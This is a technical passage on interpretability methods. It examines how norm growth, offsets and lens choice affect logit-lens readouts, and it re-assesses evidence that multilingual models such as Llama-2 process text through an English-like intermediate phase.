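| Leave out the first position, padding and positions with massive activations | If the late rise shrinks, a few unusual states caused part of it |
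| Plot renormalized and frozen-scale logit differences together | A rise in the frozen-scale curve alone comes from norm growth |
| Report rank next to KL divergence, and fit one temperature per layer | If only KL divergence improves late, and the fit removes the gap, the change is mostly one of sharpness |
| Replace each layer's average state with a suitably scaled average final state | If early readouts become sensible, a constant offset was the main problem |
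| Subtract the final bias, and count the distinct top tokens | A good rank that depends on the bias, or on a few common words, says little about the prompt |
| Compare cos(h_ℓ, h_L) with ‖h_ℓ‖/‖h_L‖ | A cosine below the ratio means that later layers erased part of the early state; one above it means that they reinforced it |
| Repeat the analysis with a tuned lens, and again with only its offset | If the offset accounts for the gain, the matrix was not recovering hidden content |

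The GPT-2 test shows why counting distinct tokens matters. Keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries made the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries were in two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) illustrates the last check. Its logit-lens readouts settled later for rare tokens than for common ones in five Pythia models, which could have been a fault of the lens. With tuned lenses, rare tokens still settled later in every model, and the delay was 0.73 to 1.25 times its original size. The translators were trained on random token sequences, so they may not have suited ordinary text. Still, the delay appeared with both lenses, and a shared distortion, such as one temperature for a whole layer,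 would be unlikely to produce it.

The same care applies when a study projects states onto a direction other than those in the unembedding. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) learned a direction for each layer that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and used the projections from all layers to classify new prompts. For harmful prompts, the projection rises with depth. Norm growth can't cause this rise, because they divided both the state and the direction by their norms. But the rise doesn't show that states turn toward one fixed direction, because each layer has its own.

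They also measured the effect of leaving out the normalization, using F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms.

| What they normalized | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| The learned directions | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| The directions and the states | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt give the total gain as 1.3 to 1.8 points, although their figures for Mistral differ by 2.3 points. Normalizing the states accounts for 1.2 to 1.5 points of that gain. The effect is small, probably because norms grow similarly for harmful and harmless prompts, so a trained classifier can learn to correct for the growth. With growth like GPT-2 XL's, an uncorrected curve of raw projections would rise almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41 even if the angle between state and direction never changed.

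## English-like readouts in Llama-2 re-examined

When Llama-2 translates a French word into Chinese, logit-lens readouts from its middle layers often give the answer in English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) documented this pattern in *Do Llamas Work in English?* and asked whether the model uses English as an internal intermediate language. The readout distributions are nearly flat in the early layers and shift toward the output language very late, so scale, offsets or a real change of direction could each contribute.

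### The experiment

Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, which is still about 2.6 billion Chinese tokens. Wendler and colleagues tested the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Their translation prompts give four words with their translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate, such as the French "fleur" into the Chinese "花" (flower). In the repetition task the model has to copy a word, and in the cloze task it has to fill in the word missing from a sentence. Every prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer.

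The experiments measure which language a readout favours with 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. The probability of Chinese is the probability of the correct Chinese word, and likewise for English. Further experiments use 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any that begin with the same token as the English word.

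The table shows the results for the 70B model translating into Chinese. Token energy measures how closely a state lines up with the vocabulary as a whole.

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Favoured language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

English came first in almost every combination of language, task and model size. The exception was repeating Chinese words, where Chinese rose together with English or sooner. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and back.

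### The states do not lie on a sphere

Wendler and colleagues state that, because of RMS normalization, all of the model's states lie on a sphere of radius √d. (For the 70B model, √8192 is about 90.5, not the 90.1 printed in the paper.) This is true of the rescaled vector inside each RMSNorm, before multiplication by the gain, but not of the residual stream. In the 7B model, a single residual-stream coordinate can reach about 2,600, while the sphere's radius would be 64.

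The lens normalizes each state before applying the unembedding, so the mistake doesn't affect the readouts. But it does affect the picture of a state moving on a sphere, where steps of equal length turn the state by equal angles. Because the residual stream's norm grows, later steps have to be longer to turn the state by the same angle.

### Early readouts resemble those of a random direction

An entropy of 14 bits is close to the maximum of about 15 bits for Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. One can check whether such a flat distribution needs a special explanation by calculating the entropy for a state unrelated to the vocabulary.

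Take a vector of norm √8192 that points in a random direction. Its cosine with any fixed row of the unembedding has a standard deviation of 1/√8192, or 0.011. Wendler and colleagues measured an average row norm of 1.52. Leaving out the gain, the logits therefore have a standard deviation of about

s = 90.5 × 1.52 × 0.011 ≈ 1.5

The normal approximation for entropy, ln V − s²/2, then gives 10.37 − 1.16 = 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits.

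The measured entropy of 14 bits corresponds to s ≈ 1.2, a slightly flatter distribution. Early readouts are therefore about what an unrelated direction would produce. Their flatness can't come from the small norm of early states, because normalization removes that difference in norm.

The gain could change this comparison considerably. If it doubled every coordinate, s would be about 3 and a random direction would give only about 8 bits. Early states, at 14 bits, would then give much flatter distributions than random directions do, which would mean they have little component along the directions the unembedding reads. Anyone with the model's weights could settle this by passing random vectors through the final normalization and the unembedding.

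A flat readout also doesn't rule out a weak preference for the right word. Large outlier dimensions could shrink such a preference so much that it would barely show in the probabilities that Wendler and colleagues plot. The rank of the right word would be a more sensitive measure.

### A gradual turn can look sudden

English probability rises sharply near the middle of the network. Under the same assumptions, we can estimate how far a state must turn toward one token's row before that token's probability reaches one half. If all the other logits behave like those of a random direction, their exponentials sum to about exp(10.37 + 1.16), so the token reaches this probability when its logit is about 11.5.

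| Cosine with the token's row | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2.8 | 0.02% |
| 0.04 | 5.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.06 | 8.3 | 4% |
| 0.08 | 11.0 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 13.8 | 90% |

The probability reaches one half at a cosine of 0.084, when the state is still at an angle of 85 degrees to the row. If the cosine rose by the same small amount at every layer, the probability would stay near zero for many layers and then jump. The sharp rise in probability in the middle of Llama-2 is therefore compatible with a steady change of direction. Plotting the logit relative to the average logit would show whether the change is abrupt.

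### English ahead of Chinese

The English and Chinese scores at a given layer come from the same normalized state, so scale can't explain why English ranks above Chinese, though it can change the size of the gap.

Suppose the English word has a logit of 14 and the Chinese word 12, with the same random background as before. Their probabilities are about 82% and 11%. If an outlier dimension that the unembedding ignores grows large enough to halve every logit, the probabilities fall to about 2.5% and 0.9%. English still leads, but the readout would no longer show a clear English phase.

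Wendler and colleagues average probabilities over prompts, so a few sharp readouts can dominate the average. The layer at which the Chinese curve overtakes the English one therefore depends partly on sharpness. Counting the prompts on which the English word outranks the Chinese one would remove that dependence.

Llama-2's RMSNorm has no bias, so the final normalization adds no constant preference for English words. The gain and the unembedding could still favour them, because the gain weights some coordinates more than others and the unembedding's rows differ in length, with a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. At the same angle to the state, a row one standard deviation longer than average gets a logit 15% higher than a row of average length. This raises a logit of 12 by 1.8, which multiplies the odds by six. If English words tend to have longer rows than Chinese ones, part of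 the English lead could come from that.

The lens uses the same gain and unembedding rows at every layer, so they can't explain why the readout switches from English to Chinese. The residual-stream state must change direction for Chinese to overtake English.

### What token energy measures

Token energy compares a state's alignment with the vocabulary to the alignment of tokens with one another. Let u_v be token v's row of the unembedding. Then

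E(h)² = mean over v of cos²(u_v, h) / mean over v and w of cos²(u_v, u_w)

A state as close to the vocabulary as a typical token is to other tokens has an energy E of 100%. The cosines divide out the state's norm, so growth in the norm alone can't raise E. The paper also gives a shorter form that replaces ‖h‖² with d, which is correct only for normalized states. For raw states, this form would rise with the norm, so the flat curve before layer 70 suggests that the calculation used normalized states.

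The starting value of 20% is hard to interpret without a baseline for random directions. A random direction has a root-mean-square cosine of 0.011 with the rows. If the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of rows were 0.055, a random direction would also score 20%. If it were lower than 0.055, a random direction would score higher than 20%, and early states would be unusually far from the vocabulary.

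Because token energy averages over all 32,000 tokens, a strong preference for one word hardly affects it. Raising a single cosine to 0.084 adds only about 0.2% to the mean squared cosine of a random direction. The readout can therefore become very confident at around layer 41 while token energy stays flat. For the same reason, the rise in token energy after layer 70 requires the state to become better aligned with many unembedding rows at once, not just with the row for one Chinese word.

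Wendler and colleagues attribute the rise to the model discarding information that the next token doesn't need. This is arithmetically possible, since erasing a component that the unembedding ignores and that holds 56% of the squared norm would raise token energy from 20% to 30%. The component is unlikely to be a massive activation, because those in the smaller Llama-2 models don't occur at a final quotation mark, but it could be an ordinary outlier dimension.

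Late layers may instead add a component that all rows of the unembedding matrix share. This would raise every logit by a similar amount, which the softmax cancels, but it would still raise token energy. The energy curve alone can't show whether late layers erase old content, add such a component or write something more specific to the answer.

Norm growth can also contribute to the rise through the size of late writes relative to the existing state. Suppose the last ten layers add content that is unrelated to that state. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, the new content makes up 59% of the final squared norm, and its token energy must be 35% to bring the total to 30%. If the norm grows by only 1% per layer, the new content makes up 18%, and its token energy must be 56%. The late rise is a change of direction in either case, but larger writes can produce it with a lower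 token energy.

### How later studies normalize

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the same English phase in ordinary text in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They ran Llama-3 on Chinese sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities of the next Chinese token and its English translation. In early layers, neither token was more probable than under a uniform distribution, which agrees with the random-direction calculation. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was more probable than the Chinese one.

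Wu and colleagues' formula applies the unembedding directly to the state, with no final normalization. The formula in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) normalizes the model's input instead of the state. Both may be shorthand for the standard lens. If Wu and colleagues used their formula as written, the English token's lead still can't come from the state's norm, because both tokens are scored from the same state. But leaving out the normalization's gain could change the tokens' order.

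Another of their measurements avoids the problem by using cosine similarity. The cosine between the middle-layer states for a Chinese sentence and its English translation reached values above 0.8. A constant offset could produce high cosines between any two sentences, so the more informative result is that translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were.

This also helps interpret results from BLOOM, a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. Wu and colleagues saw no dominant language in its middle-layer readouts, where the top tokens were mostly symbols without clear meaning. Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens works badly on BLOOM, so the lack of an English phase in these readouts is weak evidence about the model. Translations still had similar hidden states, as measured by cosine similarity.

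Norm could matter more in a study of Aya-23, Cohere's model trained on 23 languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) reports reading the residual stream "before layer normalization", multiplying it by the unembedding and applying a probability threshold of 0.1. Taken literally, this is a raw readout, so its sharpness depends on the norm. In a vocabulary the size of Llama-2's, a token with a logit of 6 has a probability of 1% if the other 31,999 logits are 0. Doubling the norm raises that probability to 84%. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, the norm would double in about 16 layers.

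During translation from English to Chinese, Aya-23's readouts in layers 20 to 27 contained Japanese words as well as English ones, whereas Llama 3.1's were mostly English. The order of languages within a readout doesn't depend on norm, but Trinley and colleagues tested the difference between models by comparing the areas under their probability curves. If the readouts were raw, those areas would also depend on how fast each model's norm grows.

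### The English phase depends on the training data

If the English phase were purely an effect of scale, it should not depend on the language of a model's training text. *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on 166 words.

| Model | English and Japanese share of training text | Middle-layer readouts on the Japanese cloze task |
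| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 89.7% and 0.1% | English |
| Swallow-13B | 10% and 90%, in further training of Llama-2 | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | 50% and 50% | Almost no English |

Swallow is the most useful comparison because it started from Llama-2's weights. After further training on mostly Japanese text, Japanese appeared in the readouts of its middle layers, which a general effect of depth or norm would not predict. But this training could change both the hidden states and the unembedding, so the result doesn't show which of them shifted toward Japanese. Applying each model's final normalization and unembedding to the other model's states would help distinguish these possibilities if the two models still use similar coordinates.

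In one of their examples, the content changes as well as the language. When Llama-2-13B was asked in Japanese when the Japanese school year starts, its readouts went from "September", the usual start in America, to "April", then to "nine", and finally to the Japanese numeral for four, which stands for April. Rescaling a single state could not turn one month into another, although one prompt can't show how common such changes are.

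### Different probes disagree on the same states

The main challenge to the English phase comes from Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*. They applied several probes to the same states in up to 12 models, including Llama-2-7B. Two were the tuned lens and the standard logit lens, which they call "raw" although it includes the final normalization. The third was a statistical model that describes where each language's states typically lie at each layer and then estimates which language a new state resembles.

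On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than either alternative did. The difference was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Norm growth is unlikely to be the cause, because both lenses apply the final normalization and the statistical model has separate settings for every layer.

The other two probes also have biases, so the disagreement doesn't establish that the logit lens is wrong. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because they expected its training to "optimize away" any English phase. The statistical model learned from states the language model produced while reading each language, so it may detect the language of the prompt instead of the language in which an answer is forming. Bayazit and colleagues accept that they can't determine which probe best reflects the computation.

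Their comparison suggests that part of the English signal is a general preference for English words. The logit lens gave English more probability on open-ended text than in translation tests that counted only known answers. A constant offset toward English tokens would have this effect, and a tuned lens could learn to remove it. Running the tuned lens with only its offset would show how much of the English signal this removes.

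In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed that the language of a readout can depend on the language of the text used to fit the lens. They fitted one Jacobian lens to English text and another to Chinese text, then applied both to the same states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese-fitted lens gave the Chinese name for London. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses had different top tokens on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Refitting a lens on other text in the same language changed the top token on only 1% to 10% of prompts.

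Both lenses read the same state, so the state's norm can't cause the difference. The result mainly weakens conclusions from fitted lenses, such as Gurnee and colleagues' English readings of a Chinese prompt. The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, but it uses an unembedding and a gain that Llama-2 learned from mostly English data. An English top token therefore shows that the state is closer to the English word under that readout, not that the computation takes place in English.

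### Changing the state and watching the output

Experiments that alter a state and observe the model's actual output don't depend on a lens. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, chose sentences that Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last prompt token's state from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time.

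To separate language from content, Qian and Scherrer also tried a state from an unrelated sentence and an average over many successful runs. The average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. If the states have a typical pairwise cosine of 0.5, their average has only about 71% of their norm, and the updates of later layers would outweigh it more easily. They therefore rescaled the average to the typical norm of the states at that layer, so that its length could not explain a failure to change the output.

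When the successful run's target was English, copying states from layers 15 to 16 switched the output to English. The unrelated sentence and the rescaled average worked as well as the matching sentence. Content began to transfer one layer later. On a four-choice reading test, copying the matching state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the unrelated state and the average stayed near chance. Switches between languages other than English took effect only at around layer 24. The same order appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

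The push toward English thus behaves like a constant offset that doesn't depend on the sentence. It also changes what the model writes, so it can't be only an artifact of the final normalization or the unembedding. Qian and Scherrer call it an English default, but their evidence that it is a default is less direct, because the copied states came from prompts that asked for English and may have carried that instruction.
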